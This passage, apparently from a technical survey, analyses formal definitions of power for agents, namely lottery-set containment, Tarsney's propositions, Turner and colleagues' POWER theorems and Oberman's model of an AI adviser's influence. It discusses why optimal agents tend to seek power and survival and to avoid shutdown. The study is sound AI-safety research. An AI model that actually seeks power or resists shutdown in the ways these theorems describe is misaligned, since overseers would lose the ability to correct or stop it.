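The same problem arises when sets of probability distributions represent uncertainty instead of options. *The intersection probability* (2022) notes that bounds on the probabilities of events alone cannot describe every convex set of probabilities, and credits the point to the statistician Peter Walley. Bounds on expected values are enough. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) states the general result that each closed convex set of probabilities corresponds to exactly one way of assigning lowest expected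 values to gambles. A gamble here pays an amount that depends on the outcome, so it acts as a graded utility function.

### What a random agent would choose

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to ask whether agents would tend to seek power when we know nothing about their goals. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random from any probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of different outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is. It must give positive probability to every region of utility functions with non-zero volume. It must also give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

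By his Proposition 1, if L(t) properly contains L(t′), a random agent offered the two trees is more likely to choose t, whichever permitted distribution its utilities come from. The agent never strictly prefers t′, because every lottery it could get from t′ is also available from t. But it sometimes strictly prefers t. Some lottery is in L(t) but not in L(t′), and by the separating-hyperplane argument, some utility function ranks this lottery above everything in L(t′) by a margin δ. Changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 cannot reverse that preference. The utility functions within this range fill a region of non-zero volume, so the agent has one of them with positive probability.

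The advantage can fall well short of certainty. Suppose a robot can start in the garden or in the hall with sound doors, and its utilities for the garden and the cellar are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Half the time it prefers the cellar, so it chooses the hall. Otherwise it prefers the garden, which it can get from either place, so it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the hall 75% of the time.

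Proposition 2 is stronger. If L(t′) lies in the interior of L(t), a random agent chooses t with probability 1. The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, so moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves on its best lottery in L(t′). Because that best lottery is in the interior of L(t), the improved lottery is still in L(t) if the shift is small enough, so the agent can do strictly better from t.

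Interiority is hard to satisfy because every lottery in the smaller set must give every outcome a nonzero probability, so that there is room to lower it. No state, however many options it offers, can have more power than the garden in this sense. This is the right result, since a robot that likes the garden best gains nothing by being elsewhere.

### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is worth having by definition. But free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense, and we don't conclude from this that a superintelligent AI will collect them.

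Tarsney grants that his first two propositions are elementary, but one of his two replies is that they imply something about the risks an agent would accept. Suppose a robot is on the landing, with its garden probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, and can try to get to the hall, which offers 0.3 to 0.8. If it fails, it ends up in whichever room it likes less. A robot that prefers the garden will try if the probability of failure is below 1/8, since 7/8 × 0.8 = 0.7. One that prefers the cellar will accept a probability of up to 1/7. Interiority implies that every robot with a preference accepts some risk, whereas under inclusion alone only some do.

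His other reply is that inclusion covers several more specific things that agents are supposed to want, including survival and free information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so survival includes destruction if the agent could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. For free information, suppose two unmarked doors lead to the garden and the cellar, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Its chance of reaching the garden is 1/2 whatever it does. If it can read a label first, it can have any chance from 0 to 1, including 1/2 if it ignores the label. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never lowers expected utility, and here that is because it never removes a lottery.

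The equivalence theorem supports part of Gallow's complaint. If containment amounts to being at least as good for every goal, it follows trivially that agents with any goal have a reason to want it. That isn't enough to predict what agents will do, because, as Gallow points out, something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but most don't try to make a billion dollars, because the attempt would demand too much of them and probably fail. The dominance axiom depends only on what is useful to have. A definition of containment is supposed to identify the cases where one state is better whatever the agent wants, and it is useful because we can apply it by comparing the lotteries alone, without checking each goal.

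### Larger menus and finer outcomes

Gallow also denies that more options are always better. A longer menu takes more time to consider, and having more choices than other people may make them resentful. Dekel and colleagues add that extra options can be tempting, and that it sometimes helps to commit in advance. One can answer that these drawbacks belong in the description of the outcomes. "The garden, with resentful neighbours" is a different outcome from "the garden", so the longer menu doesn't contain the shorter one and the axiom doesn't apply.

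This answer protects the axiom but can leave it with nothing to rank. Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if outcomes are described in so much detail that no outcome could follow from two different acts. The sets of lotteries available after two different acts then share no members, so neither set can contain the other. He holds that real decisions are of this kind. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, may mind the time it would lose by seizing resources first. Containment can rank the results of different acts only after a modeller has decided that some differences between outcomes don't matter.

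Inclusion rarely ranks real choices, but Tarsney, who takes outcomes as given, defends it by comparing it with other idealisations. Theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games help us understand cases that come close, even though information is almost never free and no game repeats forever. The comparison is fair when one set nearly contains another. If the left door fails once in a thousand tries, for example, a robot with utilities between 0 and 1 loses at most 0.001 by starting in the hall instead of the garden. The comparison doesn't help with grand-world decisions, where the sets have no outcomes in common and so aren't close.

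Inclusion also applies more often at the top of the scale of power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The option set is then the set of all lotteries, which contains every other option set. Small changes in lotteries produce only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that his results would predict more about AI agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power than about agents in a world where many parties hold each other in check.

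### No ranking covers every pair

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents prefer (Proposition 5). The proof uses two trees with the same n outcomes, where n is at least 3.

- In the "eliminate" tree, the agent chooses one outcome to rule out, and each of the others has probability 1/(n − 1).
- In the "boost" tree, the agent chooses one outcome to have probability 3/(n + 2), and each of the others has probability 1/(n + 2).

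An agent that is easy to please has utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for all the rest. It gets 1 from the eliminate tree, where it can rule out the bad outcome, but only (n + 1)/(n + 2) from the boost tree, which leaves the bad outcome some chance. An agent that is hard to please has utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. It gets 1/(n − 1) from the eliminate tree and 3/(n + 2) from the boost tree, which is more. With three outcomes, the easily pleased agent gets 1 from the eliminate tree and 0.8 from the boost tree, while the other gets 0.5 and 0.6.

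Tarsney's three conditions can all be met by a distribution that produces almost only easily pleased agents, or by one that produces almost only agents that are hard to please. Any complete ranking must put one tree at least as high as the other. Whichever tree that is, a random agent from one of these distributions is almost certain to choose the other tree. Relaxing inclusion by letting outcomes change places, as Tarsney does elsewhere in the paper, cannot avoid this result, because the result applies to every relation.

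Knowing more about the distribution would settle the comparison between this pair. Suppose three outcomes have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Rescale them so that the best is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one v. The agent prefers the eliminate tree when (1 + v)/2 exceeds 0.6 + 0.2v, or when v is above 1/3. Since v is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, two-thirds of agents choose the eliminate tree. But this figure depends on an assumption about goals that is not part of the dominance axiom.

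The same is true of numerical scores for lottery sets. Dekel and colleagues consider complete rankings that satisfy the weak form of the dominance axiom, vary continuously and don't change when we mix both sets in the same proportion with a third. They prove that every such ranking comes from a weighted sum of the best expected utilities h_S(u) over many utility functions, with no negative weights. The two scores for the hall and the porch fit this pattern. "Highest probability of the garden" puts all the weight on wanting the garden. The width of the interval puts equal weight on wanting the garden and wanting the cellar. For the hall, the best chances are 0.8 and 0.7, and their sum minus 1 gives the width, 0.5.

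One candidate measure Tarsney considers is the average, over all events, of the highest probability the agent can give each event. This puts equal weight on every yes-or-no goal and none on graded ones. With three outcomes, it scores the eliminate tree at 0.69 and the boost tree at 0.65. It scores both control panels at 0.75, although the six-button panel contains the other and is better for half of the possible orders of preference. The measure therefore satisfies the weak form of the axiom but not the strict form. A score that gives some weight to every region of utility functions satisfies both because, by the argument for Proposition 1, the larger set is strictly better throughout at least one such region.

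## Sets of visit distributions

Lotteries over final outcomes describe an agent's options well if its environment always ends, but many don't. A robot that patrols a warehouse may collect reward in every room it passes through, for as long as it runs, and the room where it finishes may not matter. To compare such an agent's options, we need to describe its whole future.

### Counting discounted visits

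The standard description is the visit distribution, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state. For a policy that starts in s, the entry for state t is

f(t) = P(s₀ = t) + γP(s₁ = t) + γ²P(s₂ = t) + …, with s₀ = s.

Suppose γ is 0.9 in the house with sound doors. A robot that starts in the hall and takes the left door is in the hall once and in the garden at every later step, which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to the garden. Its visit distribution over the hall, the garden and the cellar is (1, 9, 0). Taking the right door gives (1, 0, 9). A robot that starts in the garden has only one visit distribution, (0, 10, 0). The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, because the robot is in exactly one place at every step.

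The value of a policy is the sum of f(t)R(t) over all states t, so two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good for every discounted goal. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of visit distributions that an agent can produce from s if it always takes the same action in the same state. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on their model, as Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

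Some members of F(s) are never needed to get the most reward. Suppose a robot starts in a study and at each step can either stay where it is or walk between the study and a pantry. Over the study and the pantry, its three visit distributions are (10, 0) if it stays, (1, 9) if it moves to the pantry for good, and about (5.26, 4.74) if it walks back and forth. The third is a mixture of the other two, so it is never better than both of them. Turner and colleagues call a member of F(s) non-dominated if some reward function and some discount rate make it strictly better than every other member. They prove that a member that is non-dominated at one discount rate is non-dominated at every rate between 0 and 1, possibly with a different reward function. They also prove that removing all the dominated members never lowers the optimal value.

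The non-dominated members are the corners of the convex hull of F(s), so comparing hulls ignores the other members, while comparing the raw sets includes them. If the pantry door locked behind the robot, the study would lose only the back-and-forth option. With raw sets, the strict form of the dominance axiom therefore gives the study more power when the door is unlocked, although no goal in the model benefits.

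### Why no state contains another

Oberman uses these sets to order states, defining x as at least as powerful as x′ when F(x) contains F(x′). Oberman's F(x) differs slightly from Turner and colleagues' because it counts state-action pairs, is rescaled so that the entries add up to 1, and includes all policies, which makes it convex. As with lotteries, x ranks at least as high as x′ exactly when its optimal value is at least as high for every goal.

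This order is attractive because it needs no assumption about which goals are likely. Critics of the power-seeking theorems have objected to that kind of assumption. A result proved for the order also holds for every scalarization.

But within a single MDP, the order never ranks two different states. To see why, take any state s′ and a reward function that gives 1 in s′ and 0 everywhere else. The optimal value V*(s′) is at least 1, because the agent is already there. An agent that starts in some other state s collects nothing until it first arrives in s′. If it arrives at step N, everything it collects from then on shrinks by the factor γ^N, and N is at least 1. Once there, it can do no better than V*(s′). Therefore

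V*(s) ≤ γV*(s′) < V*(s′).

At least one goal is better served from s′ than from s, so F(s) does not contain F(s′). Swapping s and s′ in the argument shows that F(s′) does not contain F(s). Allowing randomised policies doesn't change this, because they never raise the optimal value. Recording actions doesn't change it either, because the reward for being in s′ can be the same whatever the agent does there.

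In the simplest case, the agent can only move from s to s′, and it can never leave s′. Over these two states, the only visit distribution from s is (1, 9), and the only one from s′ is (0, 10). If the goal is to be in s′, the value of s is 9 and the value of s′ is 10. After one step, an agent that starts in s has exactly the same future as an agent in s′, yet the order does not rank the two states.

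Any assignment of numbers to the states of an MDP then satisfies the dominance axiom, including one that gives the locked cellar a million and every other room zero. The definition fails the first of the four tests completely, and it passes the others only because it produces no rankings that could be wrong or fragile. This happens because the definition considers such a broad range of goals. Containment requires that none of them favours s′, and one of them is to be in s′ right now. The discounted version of reach probabilities had the same defect for the same reason.

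### Leaving out the starting state

One repair is to ignore the visit that the agent is making already. Turner and colleagues do this in their measure of power:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1, where the average optimal value itself tends to grow without limit. They show that the formula equals the average of the best rescaled value, (1 − γ)V, that the agent can get from its next step onwards.

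We can trim visit distributions in the same way, by removing the visit at step 0 and dividing the rest by γ. The hall's two visit distributions become (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and the garden's remains (0, 10, 0). The hall's trimmed set now properly contains the garden's, as it did for lotteries. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the hall's POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such rewards, and the garden's is 1/2.

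This works whenever every distribution over next states that the agent can get from s′ is also available from s, either through a single action or by randomising. The agent in s can then copy the first move of an agent in s′ and behave identically afterwards. Containment of the trimmed hulls implies that POWER(s) is at least POWER(s′) for every distribution of reward functions, because for each reward function the best value from the next step onwards is at least as high from s as from s′. Turner and colleagues' theorems start from a looser relation, in which one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, and reach a weaker conclusion.

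The copying may require memory. Suppose the robot can stay in the study or walk to the pantry, but must leave the pantry at once. From the pantry, the trimmed visit distributions over the study and the pantry are (10, 0) and (5.26, 4.74), because the robot goes to the study and then either stays there or alternates between the two rooms. From the study, they are (10, 0) and (4.74, 5.26), because a robot that alternates goes to the pantry first. To get (5.26, 4.74) from the study, the robot would have to stay for one step and then alternate. A policy without memory or randomness can't do this, since it always takes the same action in the study.

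The robot can get the same visit distribution by tossing a weighted coin at the start. If it stays forever with probability 0.1 and alternates forever with probability 0.9, its expected visits to the study are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.74, or about 5.26. With discounting, such a match is always possible. Memory never raises the optimal value of an MDP, a standard result that Turner and colleagues also use. By the equivalence between containment and value, the visit distribution of any policy with memory therefore lies in the hull of the visit distributions of policies without memory. The repair is sound for hulls but can fail for the raw sets.

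Trimming removes only a one-step delay. Suppose a doorstep leads only into the hall. Its trimmed visit distributions over the hall, the garden and the cellar are (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), so they don't include the garden's (0, 10, 0). The doorstep offers the same choice of final room as the hall, but it isn't ranked against the garden because the robot reaches the garden one step later than it would from the hall.

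A delay that prevents containment can make little difference to a patient agent. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step with certainty and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99.

### Long-run averages

Delays matter less as γ approaches 1, and taking the limit removes them. The recurrent state distribution of a policy is the limit of (1 − γ)f(t) as γ approaches 1. It gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Visits to the hall disappear, because one visit multiplied by 1 − γ shrinks to zero. The hall and the doorstep then have the same two recurrent state distributions, all time in the garden and all time in the cellar. If the agent always ends up in a state it can't leave, the recurrent state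 distribution is the lottery over final states. The definition also covers agents that never settle. For example, a robot that alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each.

In this limit, POWER becomes the average, over reward functions, of the best long-run reward per step. Containment also becomes much easier to satisfy. *If the agent can get from s to s′ with probability 1, the convex hull of the recurrent state distributions from s contains the hull of those from s′.*

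1. Let the agent travel from s to s′, arriving at step N, and switch on arrival to any policy π that it could have followed from s′.
2. For a given reward function, its value is the expected reward on the way plus E[γ^N] times the value of π from s′.
3. Multiply by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1. In a finite MDP, the agent can choose a route with a finite expected length, so the reward on the way contributes nothing in the limit. E[γ^N] approaches 1, because the agent is certain to arrive. What remains is the long-run average reward of π from s′.
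4. The switch requires memory, but at each discount rate some policy without memory does at least as well. There are only finitely many policies without memory or randomness, so the best long-run average among them is also at least as high as that of π.
5. This holds for every reward function, so containment of the hulls follows by the separating-hyperplane argument.

The hall and the doorstep now have equal option sets, and each properly contains the garden's.

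The hull is necessary. Suppose a robot at a gate can either enter room A permanently or step into a revolving door, which is equally likely to let it into room B permanently or return it to the gate. If the robot starts in the door, it can have an even chance of ending in A or B by entering A if it returns to the gate. If it starts at the gate, a policy without memory or randomness leads either to A for certain or, after enough turns of the door, to B for certain. The robot could get the even chance by trying the door exactly once, which takes memory, or by tossing a coin at the start. If every action had only one possible result, the raw sets would be enough, because the robot could follow its route to s′ until it first met the path of π and then stay on that path.

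How the agent randomises also matters. Suppose a robot in the hall can either stay or move to the garden for good. A single coin toss at the start can give it an even chance of staying in the hall forever or moving to the garden at once. If it tosses a fresh coin at every step instead, it is certain to leave eventually, however small the chance of leaving at each step, so its long-run share of time in the hall is zero. To get an even mixture of the two, it has to remember the first toss. With discounting, tossing a fresh coin at each step can produce the same mixture. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays with probability 10/11 at each step makes 5.5 expected discounted visits to the hall and 4.5 to the garden, which is the average of (10, 0) and (1, 9).

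Long-run averages bring back an earlier problem. If the robot can always get back to any room, even if it must wait for a lock that opens once in a million steps, all rooms have the same hull and so must have equal power.

A very patient agent, with γ slightly below 1, may still act on delays that don't matter in the limit. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the recurrent state distributions from one state include all the non-dominated ones from another. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER in the limit is 3/4 for the first state and 2/3 for the second. Yet for an agent about to choose between them, the probability that going to the second is optimal is 2/3, because passing through the first is a detour. Containment correctly ranks the options available from the two states, but it doesn't predict which state the agent will go to.

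### A 5% chance of never arriving

Delay and risk affect these definitions differently. The table shows the best score, with γ = 0.9, for the goal of being in s′, a state the agent can't leave. In the last column, the agent moves to s′ with probability 0.95 and otherwise gets permanently stuck elsewhere.

| What counts | In s′ | One step away | Two steps away | One step away, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
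| All visits | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.55 |
| Visits after the start | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Long-run share of time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A state can contain s′ only if its score matches the one in the first column. Under the long-run average, a delay of any length doesn't break containment, but any risk of never arriving does, whether it is 5% or one in a billion. With a 5% risk, the share stays at 0.95 however close γ is to 1. The proof shows that if the agent might never arrive, E[γ^N] approaches the probability of arriving, which is less than 1, as γ approaches 1. As with reach probabilities, the risk does no harm if the agent can keep trying.

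The effect of a permanent risk on the ranking depends on whether an agent in s′ can reach the dead end. If it can't, the two states become unranked, because the riskier state, s, is better for the goal of being in the dead end. If s′ instead offers a choice between the garden and the dead end, an agent there can imitate the risky journey by choosing the dead end 5% of the time. The option set of s′ then properly contains that of s, because an agent in s can't get the garden for certain. This ranking is correct for every long-run goal, but the two states would have been equal without the risk, so a tiny risk is again enough to turn a tie into a strict difference.

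### The same state under different rules

Delay is not a problem when both option sets start from the same state. Suppose someone bricks up the hall's right door. The only remaining visit distribution, (1, 9, 0), is one of the original two, (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), because both sets begin with the same visit to the hall. Adding actions without changing the existing ones always produces a set that contains the old one, even with raw sets, because every old policy is still available.

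Changing the probabilities can also produce containment, provided the agent can randomise. With the original faulty doors, the robot can reach the garden with any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. If a locksmith improves the doors so that the left one leads to the garden with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, the robot can achieve any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, it can imitate the old left door by choosing the new left door 7/8 of the time, since 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The new hull of visit distributions therefore contains the old one. More generally, containment follows if, in every state, the agent can match each of the old distributions over next states by mixing its new actions.

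Containment may fail, however, if visit distributions record actions as well as states, as Oberman's do, because an imitation then has to reproduce the actions too. The imitation here uses the right door an eighth of the time, and the original didn't. Someone who wants both to use the left door and to end up in the cellar was better off before the repair, when the left door led there 20% of the time instead of 10%.

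### What a person can guarantee

Oberman's main application compares one state under different rules. It concerns a person who consults an AI system that can only give advice. The state x describes the person's task, and a number ε between 0 and 1 describes the adviser's influence. In each round, the person follows the adviser's message with probability ε and otherwise does what they intended. For example, ε may rise as a driver checks a route less and less often because the directions keep proving right. Oberman lets ε change over time in the full model but holds it fixed when defining power.

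With ε above zero, the futures open to the person depend on what the adviser says, so F(x) is not well defined until we specify the messages. Oberman therefore defines power by what the person can secure against the worst possible messages. The guaranteed value for a utility function u is

W_u(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of the min over the adviser's policies of V_u(x, ε).

The person's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on the messages. The person's power is the list of guaranteed values, one for each u. One situation gives the person at least as much power as another if its value for every u is at least as high. When ε is 0, the messages have no effect and the order reduces to containment of the sets F. Taking the worst case follows the republican idea in political philosophy that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that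 never happens.

Oberman states in Lemma 1 that raising ε never raises any guaranteed value, so the person's power falls or stays the same for every goal. The lemma depends on an assumption called echo. For every state and every action the person could take there, the adviser must have some message, or random mix of messages, that directs the same action and leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. The adviser can therefore always tell people to do what they were going to do anyway. Oberman considers this realistic for a language model, whose messages can be almost any text.

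The proof again uses imitation. Suppose influence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The stronger adviser can send the weaker adviser's messages 40% of the time and echo the person's own intention the other 60%. The person then follows the old messages with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and does what they intended with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, where the second term comes from the echo. Every action and every next state has the same probability as before, so the stronger adviser can do any damage the weaker one could. By the same argument, for any fixed behaviour of the person, the set of futures the adviser can bring about at a lower ε is contained in the set it can bring about at a higher ε.

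In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses between tasks A and B in each round and values only A, at 1 per round. The worst adviser directs B, so the guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed total is 10 with no influence, 8 with ε = 0.2 and 5 with ε = 0.5. The guarantee falls even if the actual adviser always echoes the person's choice and the person therefore receives the full 10.

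Without echo, the result can reverse. Suppose a driver finds the right road half the time without help, and the only message a navigation device can send leads to the right road 90% of the time. The driver's guaranteed chance of success is 0.5 with no influence and 0.7 with ε = 0.5. This case can't occur under echo, because the device would also have a message that reproduces the driver's unreliable choice.

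Oberman also limits how much a person can lose. With utilities between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 5, half the maximum total of 10. The loss in the example with tasks A and B is only 0.5 because each round starts afresh. Losses are larger if bad advice has lasting effects. For example, if following one piece of bad advice can leave the person in a worthless state for good, the guaranteed value at the same ε and γ is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, a loss of 3.1.

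The lemma covers people who ignore a message's content whenever they don't comply with it. Someone told to turn left might instead infer that there is traffic ahead and find a third route. Such a person can guarantee at least as much as the people the lemma covers at every ε, and exactly as much when ε is 0 or 1. Oberman leaves open whether their guarantee falls steadily in between.

Lists of guaranteed values are more general than option sets. In the example with tasks A and B, the list for ε = 0.2 is the same as if the person could choose any share of time on A between 0.2 and 0.8. For ε = 0.8, no set of futures produces the list. The person can guarantee only 0.2 per round whether they want A or B, but any single future spends at least half the discounted time on one of the two tasks. Because there may be no option set to measure, scores that respect the order must take lists of guaranteed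 values as input.

These lists can also rank different states, provided the levels of influence differ. Suppose a person can move freely between two rooms, an adviser can direct them to either, and their goals depend only on which room they are in. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed value is the reward of the starting room plus 9 times a weighted average of the two rewards, with weight 1 − ε on the better room and ε on the worse. Now suppose one person starts in the first room with no adviser, and another starts in the second room with influence ε. If a goal favours the second room, the second person gains d, the difference between the two rewards, by starting there, but loses 9εd to the adviser's influence. The first person therefore has at least as much power for every goal that depends only on the room once ε reaches 1/9, or about 11%.

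## Relabelling states: graph embeddings and similarity

Ordinary containment of visit distributions never ranks two different states of the same MDP. Turner and colleagues instead ask whether we could rename the states so that every visit distribution available from s′ becomes one available from s.

### A copy inside a graph

The main example is a small environment in which every action has one certain result. From a fork, the agent can shut down permanently or enter a region on the left or right. Each region has an entrance with two states beyond it. On the left, the agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return immediately to L1. On the right, it can stay in either R1 or R2 and move freely between them.

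The table shows what an agent can do from L1 and from R1, as expected discounted visits with γ = 0.9.

| Start | Plan | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | Stay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| R1 | Alternate | 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| R1 | Move to R2 and stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The two sets share no members. But if we swap the names L1 and R1, and L2 and R2, the two rows for L1 become the "stay" and "alternate" rows for R1. The last row has no counterpart on the left, because the agent can't stay in L2.

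A relabelling φ is a permutation of the states. It acts on a visit distribution by moving the entry for each state t to the state φ(t), and φ·X is the set formed by relabelling every member of X. Definition 6.1 in the paper introduces three terms.

- X′ is *similar* to X if some relabelling turns X into X′.
- A relabelling is an *involution* if applying it twice restores the original names. It then swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone.
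- X *contains a copy* of X′ if some involution turns X′ into a subset of X.

Visit distributions depend on the discount rate γ, so Definition 6.2 requires the same relabelling to work at every γ. This excludes relabellings that work at one rate only by coincidence. For example, a robot starts in the hall, moves to the garden at the next step and stays there. At γ = 0.5, the discounted visit count is 1 for each room, so swapping the two names changes nothing. At γ = 0.9, the count is 1 for the hall and 9 for the garden, so the same swap changes the distribution.

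Every future begins with a visit to the starting state, so a relabelling that turns F(s′) into part of F(s) must rename s′ as s. The initial visits then match, whereas without relabelling they kept visit distributions from ranking different states. Other delays can still prevent a match. At γ = 0.9, the hall with sound doors contains no copy of the garden, because a robot can stay in the garden but not in the hall. If the robot could also wait in the hall, the hall would contain a copy.

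The relation can distinguish between states even when the same number of states is reachable from each. Turner and colleagues compare it with empowerment, a measure of control. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Suppose an agent walks down one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In the first building, the left corridor leads only to the left room and the right corridor only to the right room. In the second, both corridors lead to both rooms. Two states are reachable at each step in either building, so empowerment is the same for every n. But the second building offers four futures instead of two, and these contain a copy of the first building's futures. An agent that prefers the left corridor and the right room can have both only in the second building.

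### Most permutations of a goal

If F(s) included F(s′) itself, s would be at least as good as s′ for every goal. Including a relabelled copy of F(s′) doesn't guarantee this. For example, a goal that gives reward 1 in L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere is worth 10 from L1 and 0 from R1. If we swap the rewards along with the state names, the goal is worth 0 from L1 and 10 from R1.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by permuting its rewards among the states. Probability distributions over reward functions have orbits too. Turner and colleagues say that s has at least as much POWER as s′ *for most* reward functions if, in every orbit,

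(number of members with POWER(s) > POWER(s′)) ≥ (number with POWER(s) < POWER(s′)).

Members that give the two states equal POWER count for neither state. When the reward function is known, POWER is the highest rescaled value the agent can get from its next step onwards.

This example counts orbit members using the five states L1, L2, R1, R2 and shutdown. It leaves out the fork and the entrances, which an agent in these states never visits. A goal that gives reward 1 in two of the five states has an orbit of ten members. R1 has more POWER than L1 for five of them, L1 has more for three, and they have equal POWER for the remaining two. For example, if the rewards are in L2 and R1, R1 has a POWER of 1 because an agent there can stay. L1 has a POWER of only 0.53 because an agent there can at best alternate between L1 and L2.

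If the goal rewards only one state, the orbit has five members and the count is tied at two to two. The technical sense of "most" allows such ties, so it is weaker than the ordinary sense.

The claim is stronger when the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed. Permuting the states then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for that member. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.67 for R1, 0.59 for L1 and 0.5 for shutdown.

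### Why the relabelling must undo itself

If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of F(s′), then POWER(s) ≥ POWER(s′) for most reward functions, at every discount rate (Proposition 6.6). P(s, R) denotes the POWER of s under the reward function R, and φR denotes R with its rewards relabelled. The same five-step proof works for distributions over reward functions.

1. If we relabel the futures and the rewards together, no total changes. So P(s′, R) is the best that the copy offers under φR. The dominated members of F(s′) don't matter, since they never raise the best value.
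2. The copy is part of F(s), so P(s, φR) ≥ P(s′, R).
3. Step 2 holds for every reward function, including φR, so P(s, φφR) ≥ P(s′, φR). Because φ undoes itself, φφR is just R, and P(s, R) ≥ P(s′, φR).
4. Suppose R favours s′, so that P(s′, R) > P(s, R). Then P(s, φR) ≥ P(s′, R) > P(s, R) ≥ P(s′, φR), which means that φR favours s.
5. Relabelling never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each member of the orbit that favours s′ therefore has its own partner that favours s.

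The proposition also has a strict clause, which applies when s has a non-dominated future outside the copy and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. In that case, it is not true that the reverse inequality holds for most reward functions. This means s has the strictly higher count in at least one orbit, though not necessarily in all of them, as the tie between R1 and L1 shows.

Only step 3 needs φ to be an involution. To see what happens without that condition, suppose there are three lifts, each with a single button that permanently sends the robot to room A, B or Z.

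| Lift | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Swapping A and B turns the red lift's lottery into the green one's, and swapping B and Z turns green into blue. To turn red into blue directly, we have to rotate all three names, so that A becomes Z, B becomes A and Z becomes B. Applying the rotation twice doesn't restore the original names.

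If rotations were allowed, the blue lift would contain a copy of the red one and should at least draw with it in every orbit. But for the goal of being in one particular room, the red lift is better if the room is A or B, and the blue lift is better only if it is Z. Blue loses by two to one. (Rewards attached to the lifts themselves don't affect this, because POWER leaves out the starting state.)

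### From states to choices

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to actions. Let F_a be the set of visit distributions an agent can produce starting from s if it always takes action a there, and suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. At the fork, for instance, the set for going right contains a copy of the set for going left. Two conclusions then follow for every discount rate, each with its own condition.

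- If a′ never leads back to s, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′, for most reward functions.
- If the agent in s can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions or an equivalent one, then a is optimal at least as often as a′, again for most reward functions.

The fork meets both conditions. Without the condition on optimality, relabelling might change the value of a third action, which could then beat the two being compared. Turner and colleagues suggest the proposition implies that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options.

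Environments rarely have symmetries exact enough to hold at every discount rate. The long-run versions require less symmetry because they compare only recurrent state distributions, the shares of time that the agent eventually spends in each state. The routes to the final states don't have to match. By Proposition 6.12, if the recurrent state distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then for most reward functions s has at least as much POWER as s′ in the limit as γ approaches 1.

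Theorem 6.13 concerns where an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward ends up. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of recurrent state distributions available from the same state, and D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that no state visited in D or D′ appears in any non-dominated recurrent state distribution outside them. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal recurrent state distribution.

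A small example shows why the theorem needs this disjointness condition. Suppose a robot can settle in the garden, settle in the study, or alternate between the study and a pantry that it must leave at once. Settling in the garden and settling in the study are copies of each other, so without the condition the theorem would imply that they are equally likely to be best when rewards are independent and uniform. But the garden is best with probability 5/12, the study with probability 1/3, and alternating with probability 1/4. Adding the alternating option lowers the study's probability more than the garden's, because alternating also visits the study. If we put both options that use the study into D, the condition holds, and D contains the best option with probability 7/12, compared with 5/12 for the garden.

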